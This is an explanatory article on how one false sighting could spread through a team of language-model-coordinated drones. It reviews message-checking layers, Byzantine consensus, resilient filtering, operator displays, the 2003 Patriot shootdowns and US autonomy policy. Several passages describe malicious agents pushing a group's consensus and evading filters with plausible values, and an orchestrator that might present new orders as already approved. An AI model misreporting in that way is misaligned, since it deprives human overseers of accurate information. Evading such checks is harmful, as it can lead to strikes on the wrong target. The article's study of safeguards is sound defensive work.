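In one of the two simulated environments, 1.5% of the objects in Llama 3.3 70B's plans for ordinary tasks did not exist, compared with 37.6% in its plans for impossible tasks. The increase was much smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 0% to 6%. Prompting the models with feedback to correct themselves did not solve the problem.

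A plan could also be wrong even if every object it mentioned was present. When a task required a washing machine and there was none, models turned on the shower instead. A drone ordered to follow a target that has left the yard could similarly follow the nearest truck.

These were mostly older models, and the main tests described the room in text. In a smaller test, Chakraborty and colleagues found fewer such errors when the models also received pictures. Drone 3 has a camera, so it may do better than these figures suggest if its instructions allow it to report that the truck is the wrong one.

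### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have planted an innocent error in one language-model drone and measured how far it spread through the team. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) lists hallucinations that spread between agents as an open problem, but doesn't measure them.

A text-only study could serve as a model for experiments with robots and drones. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in a team a misleading passage while all the agents followed the same honest procedure. A relevant false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. An irrelevant one usually reduced it by no more than 6, so the loss came mainly from the false content rather than the extra text.

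The study also shows why a test needs a comparison without messages. When one of three agents was misinformed, debate did no better than a majority vote among independent answers with the same exposure to misinformation. The apparent robustness of debate could therefore be due to the correct majority rather than the discussion.

For the truck mission, researchers could replace one of Drone 2's camera frames so that its agent reports the civilian truck as the target in its usual words. The error would then begin in perception, whereas Xie and colleagues put theirs in an agent's instructions. The same mission would have to run under several conditions:

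| Condition | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Drone 2's false report reaches the team | How many agents adopt the claim |
| The other agents never receive the report | How many would misidentify the truck on their own |
| Drone 2 correctly reports the real target | How readily the team acts on a true report |
| Drone 2 makes a false report that doesn't affect the mission | Whether any extra message disrupts the team |

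Suppose that, on average, three of the other four agents treat the truck as the target when they receive the report, and one does when they don't receive it. Messages would then account for a net increase of two agents. The increase is net because messages might mislead some agents and correct others.

The researchers would need to record movements as well as text. To find out whether Drone 4 flew to the junction because of the claim, they could remove the claim from the agent's context and rerun the decision several times. They would also have to distinguish agents that adopted the claim from agents that objected to it, which the automatic judge examined in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* sometimes failed to do.

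Other useful measurements would be the time until an agent corrected the claim, the battery power used on the wrong truck and the area left unsearched. The record should also show whether each agent that adopted the claim had a clear camera view of the truck when it did so. That would separate agents that couldn't check from those that could but didn't.

A second mistake could confuse the result. In 26 of the 95 failures traced in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, another fault with an independent cause also contributed. A drone might reach the yard because of the planted report and then misread the truck for an unrelated reason, so the researchers would also have to check each agent's own frames.

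The experiment would also need far more runs than most of the robot studies used. If a false report did not spread in any of 20 runs, the true rate of spread could still be as high as 14%. With 100 runs, the limit would be about 3%. Simulators make that many missions practical, and researchers could also simulate lost messages and slow responses. They would still need some real flights to find out whether glare, vibration and an unreliable radio link change the rate.

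## What can stop a mistake between agents?

In the first truck mission, Drone 2's false report turned into orders for three other drones because no software checked it. Designers can add software that checks messages, checks orders or combines several agents' reports. These measures work on what agents tell one another, so they suit error cascades better than common-cause failures, in which each agent makes the same mistake from its own camera images. Stopping a common-cause failure requires evidence from a different kind of source.

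### Checking each claim in a message

Xie and colleagues built a protective layer that intercepts every message between agents and leaves the topology unchanged. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the claims that the system has already confirmed.
3. If a claim follows from the confirmed ones, it passes.
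4. If a claim contradicts them, the software stops the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the software removes the claim.
5. If a claim does neither, the software holds it as uncertain and applies one of three policies.

Speed, the policy that uses the fewest resources, forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag. Balanced first tries to verify those from hub agents, and Strict tries to verify them all. To verify a claim, the software looks for outside evidence and a language model judges it. If a claim remains unresolved, the system forwards it with a tag but doesn't add it to the confirmed record.

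The researchers inserted false claims and compared the layer with three alternatives. In the first, each agent reviewed its own output before sending it. The second, an existing safety filter called AGrail, checked whole messages. The third checked only whether each handoff between agents followed a permitted route. Tokens in the table are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The last two columns cover only runs with a usable, uncontaminated result.

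| Protection | Result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Route check | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

AGrail and the route check often kept the false claim out only by preventing the team from finishing its work. A drone team protected this way would rarely find the truck it was looking for, though it might never follow the wrong one.

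The paper's main claim is that the layer prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for Speed, whose results in individual settings ranged from 58% to 100%. A third of the settings used plain false messages, which seldom reached the final result even without protection. Excluding those settings, the average is about 86% for Speed and 93% for Strict. The effect is still large, because disguised claims reached the final result in 77% to 100% of unprotected runs in the same frameworks.

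The layer also reduced how many agents adopted the claim. In LangGraph's star, the final share fell from 80% to 18% with Speed and to 4% with Strict.

The researchers also tested the layer with one part removed at a time. When the software still detected a false claim but no longer blocked or returned it, only 3.1% of results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

### What counts as confirmed in the air?

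The researchers checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base they had built. A drone team could confirm some claims from sources that no agent wrote, such as the commander's original order, a map and each aircraft's navigation data. The layer could then catch an orchestrator that moved the search area, or a drone that reported the wrong street.

None of these sources shows which vehicle is in the yard today, so Drone 2's claim would remain uncertain, and even Strict would forward it with a tag. The orchestrator might ignore the tag, or drop it when turning the report into an order. A drone team would need a stricter rule that holds every uncertain identification until another drone has looked at the vehicle. That would stop the first run at a coverage of 0.2, but the second look would take time.

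The layer could also protect a mistake. If the system wrongly confirmed that the truck was the target, Drone 3's later report of a civilian truck would contradict the confirmed record, and the software would send the report back for rewriting. The same could happen if the truck moved, because a correct report that it had reached the junction would contradict an older report that it was in the yard. Xie and colleagues don't report either failure, but their published rules seem to allow both unless confirmed claims expire.

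Checking the claims in messages may also miss mistakes in orders. "Keep the target in view" implies that the truck is the target, but a model that splits messages into claims might treat it as an instruction with nothing to check.

Checking also takes time. In the test that removed parts of the layer, unprotected runs took 41 seconds on average, so Speed added very roughly 110 seconds to a task. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second would cover more than a kilometre in that time. A one-line sighting should be much quicker to check than the long messages in those tasks, but Xie and colleagues say that the problem of meeting real-time limits is still unsolved.

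In the second run, the layer would offer little protection. Four drones would each send a fresh report of the same false claim, and if the model judging the reports had the same base model as the drones, it might accept all four.

### Recording where a claim came from

The layer records claims in a graph. Each claim has a source and a time, and links show which other claims support or contradict it. After a mission, an investigator can use the graph to trace a mistake back to its first appearance. This works even if the layer wasn't running during the mission, because the software can rebuild the graph from stored messages.

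*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record of each change an agent makes to a stored conclusion. The system would log what changed, what evidence supported the change and how reliable the source was, and it could reject a change based on weak evidence. Before passing a claim on, it would also check whether apparent agreement rests on independent evidence. The paper does not test whether such records reduce errors.

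Each report about the truck could include the identifier of the camera frame it is based on, the time, the drone, the base model that interpreted the frame and the messages the agent had already read. If Drones 1 and 3 reported the target without examining the truck, their records would lead back to Drone 2's frame. The orchestrator could then count one sighting instead of three and put the chance that the truck is the target at 31% instead of 88%. Because the records would show the overlap, the team would not need a cautious method such as covariance intersection, which assumes that the overlap is unknown.

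If Drone 3 examines the truck only after reading an order that calls it the target, its report is neither a copy nor an independent identification. The record should show both the new frame and the earlier order so that software can give the report less weight than an independent one.

Ordinary software should attach these details, because a language model could omit or invent them when rewriting a message. They add little to a radio message, but someone still has to decide how to use them. The small models that Metales and colleagues tested mostly ignored a note that several reports were copies, so having a program count the original sources would be safer than relying on the orchestrator's model to do it.

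In the second run, the record would show four separate frames and one base model. Relying on one base model makes a common-cause failure possible, but the record wouldn't show whether one had occurred.

### Checks before an order changes the plan

A system can also let agents exchange messages freely but restrict what can change the mission. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a shared record of tasks, robots, reservations and temporary restrictions. Agents can only propose changes to this record. Fixed software checks each proposal and either makes the whole change at once or leaves the record as it was.

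The table applies the checks to an order that sends Drone 1 to follow the civilian truck.

| Check | Condition | Result for the wrong truck |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | Earlier tasks are complete | Passes, because Drone 2 has "located" the target |
| Capability | The drone has the right equipment | Passes, because it has a camera |
| Energy | The battery covers the trip and a reserve | Passes |
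| Timing | The drone can arrive when required | Passes |
| Resources | No other robot has reserved what it needs | Passes |
| Existing commitments | Completed and protected work stays unchanged | Passes |

Every check gives the correct result, but Drone 1 still goes to the wrong truck. In the first row, the false claim even helps the order pass. Tang and colleagues state that the checks are reliable only if the shared record is no more favourable than reality. Their simulator doesn't include false sensor detections.

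The checks would stop other mistakes, whether one agent or several made them. For example, they would reject an order to a drone without enough battery or an assignment that another drone already had.

In a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the full system finished every task in five runs and made no invalid commitments. Two simpler planners also finished all their tasks, but averaged 133 and 200 invalid commitments. The comparison favours the full system because it counts the kinds of violations that its checks were built to reject. In a construction scenario with about 200 tasks, removing the checks led to an average of 27 invalid commitments, but the share of tasks completed after a safety audit fell only from 92% to 90%.

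In that scenario the system took roughly a tenth of a second per decision, much less time than a large language model typically takes to respond. The larger burden falls on the designers, because the software can enforce only the conditions they have written down.

The framework allows a *protective hold*, which blocks a risky commitment until the system resolves a particular doubt. To make the gate useful against the wrong-truck error, a designer could place such a hold on every order to follow or strike a vehicle until the record contains two identifications based on separate evidence.

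The shared record would also help when a correction arrives late. When something disrupts the plan, the software finds the tasks that depend on the affected part and repairs only those. If Drone 3 discovers that the truck is civilian, the system could find the orders to Drones 1 and 4 that relied on the sighting, including the order to watch the junction, and leave unrelated tasks alone. In the construction tests, the version without this repair abandoned an average of 42.5 tasks, while replanning the whole mission caused 152 disruptions to existing work. The repair works only if the record shows that those orders depended on the sighting, and it cannot recall a message that a drone has already acted on.

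### Agreement when one vehicle is faulty

A vote among all the drones could overrule Drone 2, but the vote fails if a faulty vehicle tells different things to different teammates, because they then count different votes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how many members a group needs to prevent this. Engineers use the term *Byzantine fault* for a fault that can make a component behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages.

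Three vehicles are too few to identify which one is at fault when their reports conflict. Suppose Drone 1 receives "target" from Drone 2, but Drone 3 reports that Drone 2 sent it "civilian". Drone 1 can't determine whether Drone 2 sent two different reports or Drone 3 relayed one incorrectly.

Four vehicles can solve the problem. Drone 2 sends its report to the other three, and each of them relays what it received to the other two. Each then has three versions and takes the majority. If one relay is faulty, the other two versions outvote it. If Drone 2 itself is faulty and sends three different reports, the others all end up with the same three versions and apply the same rule to them. In general, tolerating f faults requires at least

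N ≥ 3f + 1

members. Five vehicles can therefore tolerate one arbitrary fault, and tolerating two would take seven.

In a team of five, one report takes 16 messages, because the sender transmits four and each of the four recipients relays three. If all five vehicles share a report this way, the total is 80. With seven vehicles and two possible faults, a single report takes 156 messages. A failed radio link also counts towards the limit on faults, because the receivers can't distinguish it from a failed vehicle.

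The method works only if messages can take routes that avoid the faulty member. The imagined team is arranged as a star, with every message between drones passing through the orchestrator, so a faulty orchestrator can defeat any vote. Digital signatures would help. Lamport and colleagues show that if no member can forge another's signature, agreement is possible with any number of faulty members, as long as the working members can still reach one another. If the orchestrator had to forward Drone 2's signed report, it couldn't change "possible target" to "target" without the others noticing.

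However, this kind of agreement only ensures that all the working vehicles use the same input. If Drone 2 consistently reports the civilian truck as the target, the others will correctly agree that this is what Drone 2 reported. The other drones need their own observations to overrule the report. If all three see a civilian truck, a majority rule gives the right answer.

**A mistake that all the drones share exceeds the limit.** In the second run, all four drones mistakenly send "target" to everyone. The relays work perfectly and the vote is unanimous, but the result is wrong because the rule allows for only one fault and all four drones are at fault.

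Even an occasional shared mistake weakens the vote, as it did with the three checkers. If each drone misidentifies 10% of civilian trucks, and a fifth of those errors have a cause that affects all four drones, at least three will be wrong together about six times as often as if their errors were independent. Mixing base models may reduce the overlap, but under the 3f + 1 rule this helps only if the models' errors fall on different trucks.

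### Discarding the extreme values

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a position or a probability. The simplest method is for each robot to keep averaging its value with its neighbours'. But one robot that never changes its value can eventually bring all the others to that value. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a small change that prevents this. To tolerate F faulty robots, each robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own.

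Suppose all four drones have looked at the truck and can message one another directly. Drone 2's agent puts the probability that the truck is the target at 0.90, and the other agents put it at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. With F set to 1, the drone at 0.10 discards 0.90 and averages the remaining values to get 0.15. However long Drone 2 keeps reporting 0.90, the other drones' values will stay between 0.10 and 0.20.

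If the shared base model leads all four drones to start between 0.85 and 0.95, the result will stay in that range. The method can also reject a correct value. If only Drone 3 has a clear view and reports 0.10 while the others report about 0.90, they will discard its value as extreme.

Robots are guaranteed to agree only in certain networks. LeBlanc and colleagues give an exact condition, which roughly means that for any two separate groups of robots, enough members must receive values directly from enough robots outside their own group. A mesh of four drones meets this condition for one fault, but the star doesn't, because each drone receives values only from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's value differs from a drone's own, the drone discards it and always keeps its own value.

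Adding links is not always enough. In one of the paper's examples, eight robots form two groups of four, and each robot has two links to the other group. With F set to 2, each group discards everything from the other, so the two groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty. Safeguards of this kind can therefore reduce a team's ability to learn from a minority.

### Can language models follow such rules?

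The guarantees apply to agents that follow a fixed procedure, and language-model agents may not follow one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had 50 rounds to agree on one of their starting numbers. All the agents were honest, and none benefited from one number over another. They still succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, and the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

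The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-14B, reached agreement in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller one in 15.8%. Warning Qwen3-14B that some agents might be malicious lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none of them were. In runs that did include malicious agents, the groups rarely settled on a bad value and mostly ran out of time.

Berdoz and colleagues cite two 2025 studies with similar findings. Grötschla and colleagues found that coordination got worse as networks grew, and Wolf and colleagues found that a single deceptive agent could cancel out a team's gains.

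In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put ordinary filtering code between the agents. Fifteen honest agents, running on a small Llama model, tried to agree on a whole number while malicious agents pushed towards the extremes. The code removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them. In one set of ten trials with two malicious agents, the honest agents agreed once without the filter and every time with it. Under the classical rule, agreement is possible with that many faults, so the unfiltered agents usually failed at a task that a suitable procedure could have solved.

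The filter still worked when the researchers set it to expect six malicious agents but there were fewer. Discarding that many proposals is practical in a large group but not in a team of five. Anand and Pappas also note that an agent could avoid the filter by proposing values within the honest agents' range, where a mistaken but plausible sighting might also fall.

These were small models, and larger ones may do better. The experiments also didn't test whether the agents could agree on a fact, because neither had a correct answer. One accepted any number the agents agreed on, and the other accepted any of the honest agents' starting numbers. For a drone team, the results support having ordinary software run the vote, while the agents only supply their observations. The software should also have a safe default for when the vote fails or runs out of time, such as continuing to watch the truck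 without striking it.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the first report

In the 1982 paper, Lamport and colleagues accept that their method can't repair a bad input. For important inputs, they recommend using several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. The equivalent for the truck is a second identification that doesn't depend on Drone 2's camera, base model or message.

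Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that the truck is the target would rise from 31% to 64% if an independent second report agreed with Drone 2's, and fall back to 10% if it disagreed.

**Looking before reading** is the way to get a second opinion that uses the fewest resources. Software sends Drone 3 to a position with the instruction "describe the vehicle here" and withholds the other agents' reports until it has stored Drone 3's answer. This requires a flight and one extra response from the model. It prevents the error cascade because Drone 3's agent has no claim to adopt, but it doesn't prevent the shared mistake in the second run. In simulations by Giacomossi and colleagues, verifiers also vote based on their own sensors, though they don't use language models.

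The wording of the instruction matters because "confirm the target at this position" would reveal the claim to Drone 3's agent before the drone's camera captured the truck.

**A classifier that isn't a language model** can help with both routes. This could be a small neural network that takes only the camera frame and returns a vehicle type with a score. It never receives the agents' messages, so their claims can't affect its output. Its training may also give it different weaknesses from the base model. Someone has to train it on suitable pictures and measure its errors, and it may confuse the same two trucks if they look almost identical. Detection software was the weak point of the RoCo robots described earlier, so the classifier should be able to delay an order but not approve one alone.

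**A second type of sensor** can help when the cause of a mistake, such as darkness or glare, would affect other cameras too. A thermal camera could show whether the engine is warm, and a radar could measure the truck's length. The extra equipment adds weight, uses power and needs calibration. The sensor also has to measure something that distinguishes the target. If the civilian truck is the same model as the target and only the markings differ, even a correct length measurement provides no useful evidence.

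A simple program, rather than the shared base model, should compare the measured length with the length in the commander's order, so that the two identifications stay separate.

Support for these three measures comes mainly from reliability theory and experiments on other systems. No published trial appears to have compared them in a team of drones coordinated by language models. Designers would have to test each combination on the same vehicles and count how often both identifications were wrong.

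A protective hold could require Drone 3's unprompted description and the classifier's result to match the commander's order before any drone is assigned to follow the truck. If they disagree, the software can keep the hold in place and send another drone to look, but it can't determine which of them is right.

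## What can a human operator see and stop?

When two identifications conflict, software can prompt the human operator to decide, but in the first truck mission the operator saw no conflict. The operator had approved a plan for four drones to search four sectors, and a few minutes later all five agents appeared to agree that they had found the target.

### What the approval covered

After Drone 2's report, the orchestrator gave three drones new tasks. Whether it needed permission depends on whether the operator had approved only the search sectors or the broader aim of finding and following the vehicle. The public accounts of Fury leave the same question open.

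Software can keep a drone on its approved task until the operator consents to such a change, or it can make the change unless the operator vetoes it. The difference matters most when the operator is busy or the radio link is down, because if no response arrives, the drones keep searching under consent but go to the wrong truck under veto.

A veto also has to arrive in time. If Drone 3 is 600 metres from the truck and flies at 15 metres per second, the operator has 40 seconds before it gets there. The operator can still recall the drone after that, but will have more to undo. If the order is to strike on arrival, the operator may have only those 40 seconds to prevent the strike.

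If the operator must consent to every change and each of four drones gets a new task every two minutes, the operator gets a request every 30 seconds and may begin to approve requests out of habit. A more practical rule would require consent only when a change relies on a new identification, takes a drone out of its approved sector, or switches it from searching to following or striking. In the truck mission, the operator would get one request covering all three orders, because they all rely on Drone 2's sighting.

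Ordinary software should decide when to ask the operator, because an orchestrator that has accepted the sighting might describe its new orders as part of the original plan.

### Five agents and one sighting

Under the earlier assumptions, an operator who treated all five agents as independent sources would estimate a 99% chance that the truck is the target. The correct figure is 31%, because only Drone 2's agent identified the truck. Three additions to the screen would help the operator notice this.

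| Display | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Usual status screen | Five agents agree | Four drones report the target |
| Original sighting | One frame, from Drone 2 | Four frames, one from each drone |
| Independent observations | One | Four views, but one base model |
| Changes since approval | Three new tasks, all based on Drone 2's report | None |

In the first run, any of the three would show how little evidence the team has. The software could fill them in from the records of each claim's source.

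In the second run, the count of views is reassuring and no task has changed, so the operator's best chance of catching the error is to look at the frames. People don't share the base model's weaknesses, although they may make some of the same mistakes about similar trucks. The screen should show the frame before the agent's label so that the label doesn't influence the operator's judgment, just as Drone 3's agent should describe the truck before reading the others' reports.

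A typical mission in the tests of UAV-SwarmAgent produced 37 reported frames, which an operator would need about six minutes to check at 10 seconds each. The operator could check far fewer by looking only at the frames that led to a proposed change of task.

### What the Patriot crews could check

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and missiles to defend against aircraft and other missiles. It had no language models, but its crews also had very little time to judge whether the machine had identified a target correctly.

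*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes of the Patriot missile system that correspond to consent and veto. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army a decade before the invasion of Iraq about relying on automatic mode.

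A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it began its descent.

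The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. An electronic identification query to the Tornado got no reply. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The lack of a reply added little independent evidence, because it was already one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile.

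The crew couldn't easily consult anyone else either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The British inquiry concluded that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

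*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's faulty equipment and found that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules. The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributing factors.

The F-18 was shot down despite a safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado incident. Batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its own seeker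 picked up the F-18 instead.

An operator of a drone team could make a similar mistake by pressing "resume" after a pause, if that also released the orders the pause had held back.

An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

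The sources don't support calling either loss an error cascade. In the Tornado case, the battery's own computer misclassified the aircraft, and the British inquiry doesn't describe any other unit supplying or adopting that classification. In the F-18 case, the tactical director responded to the false track, but Hawley doesn't say which radar produced it or whether one unit passed it to another. He does describe an order that passed from the battalion to its batteries and had an effect the director hadn't intended.

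Too little communication seems to have been a larger problem than too much. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that US air-defence systems were poorly linked and could not reliably match one another's radar tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The board also warned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents.

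The board's figures also help explain how rare mistakes could make up such a large share of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot's two mistaken engagements amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they were two of its 11 engagements, the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Drones searching for one truck face the same problem. If they correctly dismiss 99% of 300 civilian trucks, they will still report three wrong trucks along with the real target.

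The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would have required different training as well as different software. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

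### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Hawley writes that Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even if control meant little more than having someone sitting at the control station.

The current US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the January 2023 version was the most recent. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due by 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

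The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Instead, it distinguishes two kinds of system:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it.

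Three senior officials must approve an autonomous system before formal development and again before the military fields it, with some exceptions for defensive and non-lethal uses. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

Suppose the truck team includes an armed drone, and the operator approves an order to find and destroy a truck that fits a description. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group for engagement, and a particular model of vehicle doesn't count as a specific group. The system therefore appears to be autonomous if the agents choose the truck in the yard and strike it without asking the operator. If they always show the operator that truck and wait for a decision, it appears to be semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

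The second arrangement is safer only if the operator can judge the evidence. If five agents mistake a civilian truck for a military target and the operator approves the strike because they agree, the operator has met the definition's requirement to select the target but has not caught the error.

The directive's requirements for displays help prevent this. Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to understand and audit the system's data sources. A screen that shows "five of five agents agree" gives feedback on status, but it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement on data sources if it hid that there was only one sighting.

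The directive defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Striking the civilian truck because of a false report would seem to qualify, at least if the agents chose the truck as the target. Following the truck would not, because that involves no force. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover a team that carried only cameras.

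**The directive doesn't address agents that retask one another.** Its nearest provision requires testing to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover an error cascade. Systems must also complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. That could stop an armed drone that the orchestrator had sent outside the approved area, but it wouldn't stop one from attacking the wrong truck inside that area.

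The testing rules also require testers to identify new operating states after a software change, and changes to how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. For a drone team, testers could list states such as searching, following and striking, but not every message that might lead an agent to switch between them.

Two commentaries on the pending update suggest different changes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring an orchestrator and the agents that supply it with information under the directive even when they run on unarmed vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse them with newer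 terms such as "agentic warfare".

Military doctrine is moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes revised targeting doctrine from April 2026. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that future warfare may be fast enough to require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

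### One operator and many drones

Supporters of orchestration argue that it reduces an operator's workload, which is also the aim of the Pentagon's competition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says its planned network of AI agents will give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgment central to targeting. The argument has some merit, because an operator steering four drones by hand has little attention left to check a picture of a truck. Hawley also accepts that people need a high level of automation when many missiles arrive at once.

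The main objection is that developers may be unable to verify language models well enough for this role. Some defence officials would limit generative AI to translating commands. Patriot's record is a reason for caution even with conventional software. Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of its upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. Language-model agents can receive a much wider range of inputs, and testers can try only a small share of them.

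A human supervisor who mostly watches doesn't make up for weak verification. Hawley says people are very poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then stepping in at the right moment. Automation gives them less to do from minute to minute but more indicators to monitor, and a long run of correct results makes them less likely to check. He recommends training crews on difficult cases until they learn when to distrust the system. For a drone team, those cases would include missions in which every agent agrees on the wrong truck.

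No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well operators detect a mistake that a team of language-model agents has adopted. Researchers could test this by showing recorded missions to two groups of operators. One group would see the usual status screen, and the other would also see the original frame, the number of independent observations and the changes since approval. Some missions would need to contain a real target, because otherwise an operator who rejected every sighting would get a perfect score.

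If the fuller display raised the share of operators who stopped the error from 40% to 60%, a study would need roughly 95 people in each group to be likely to detect the difference. The study should also record how long each decision took, since an operator who recognises the wrong truck after two minutes may be too late to stop a strike.
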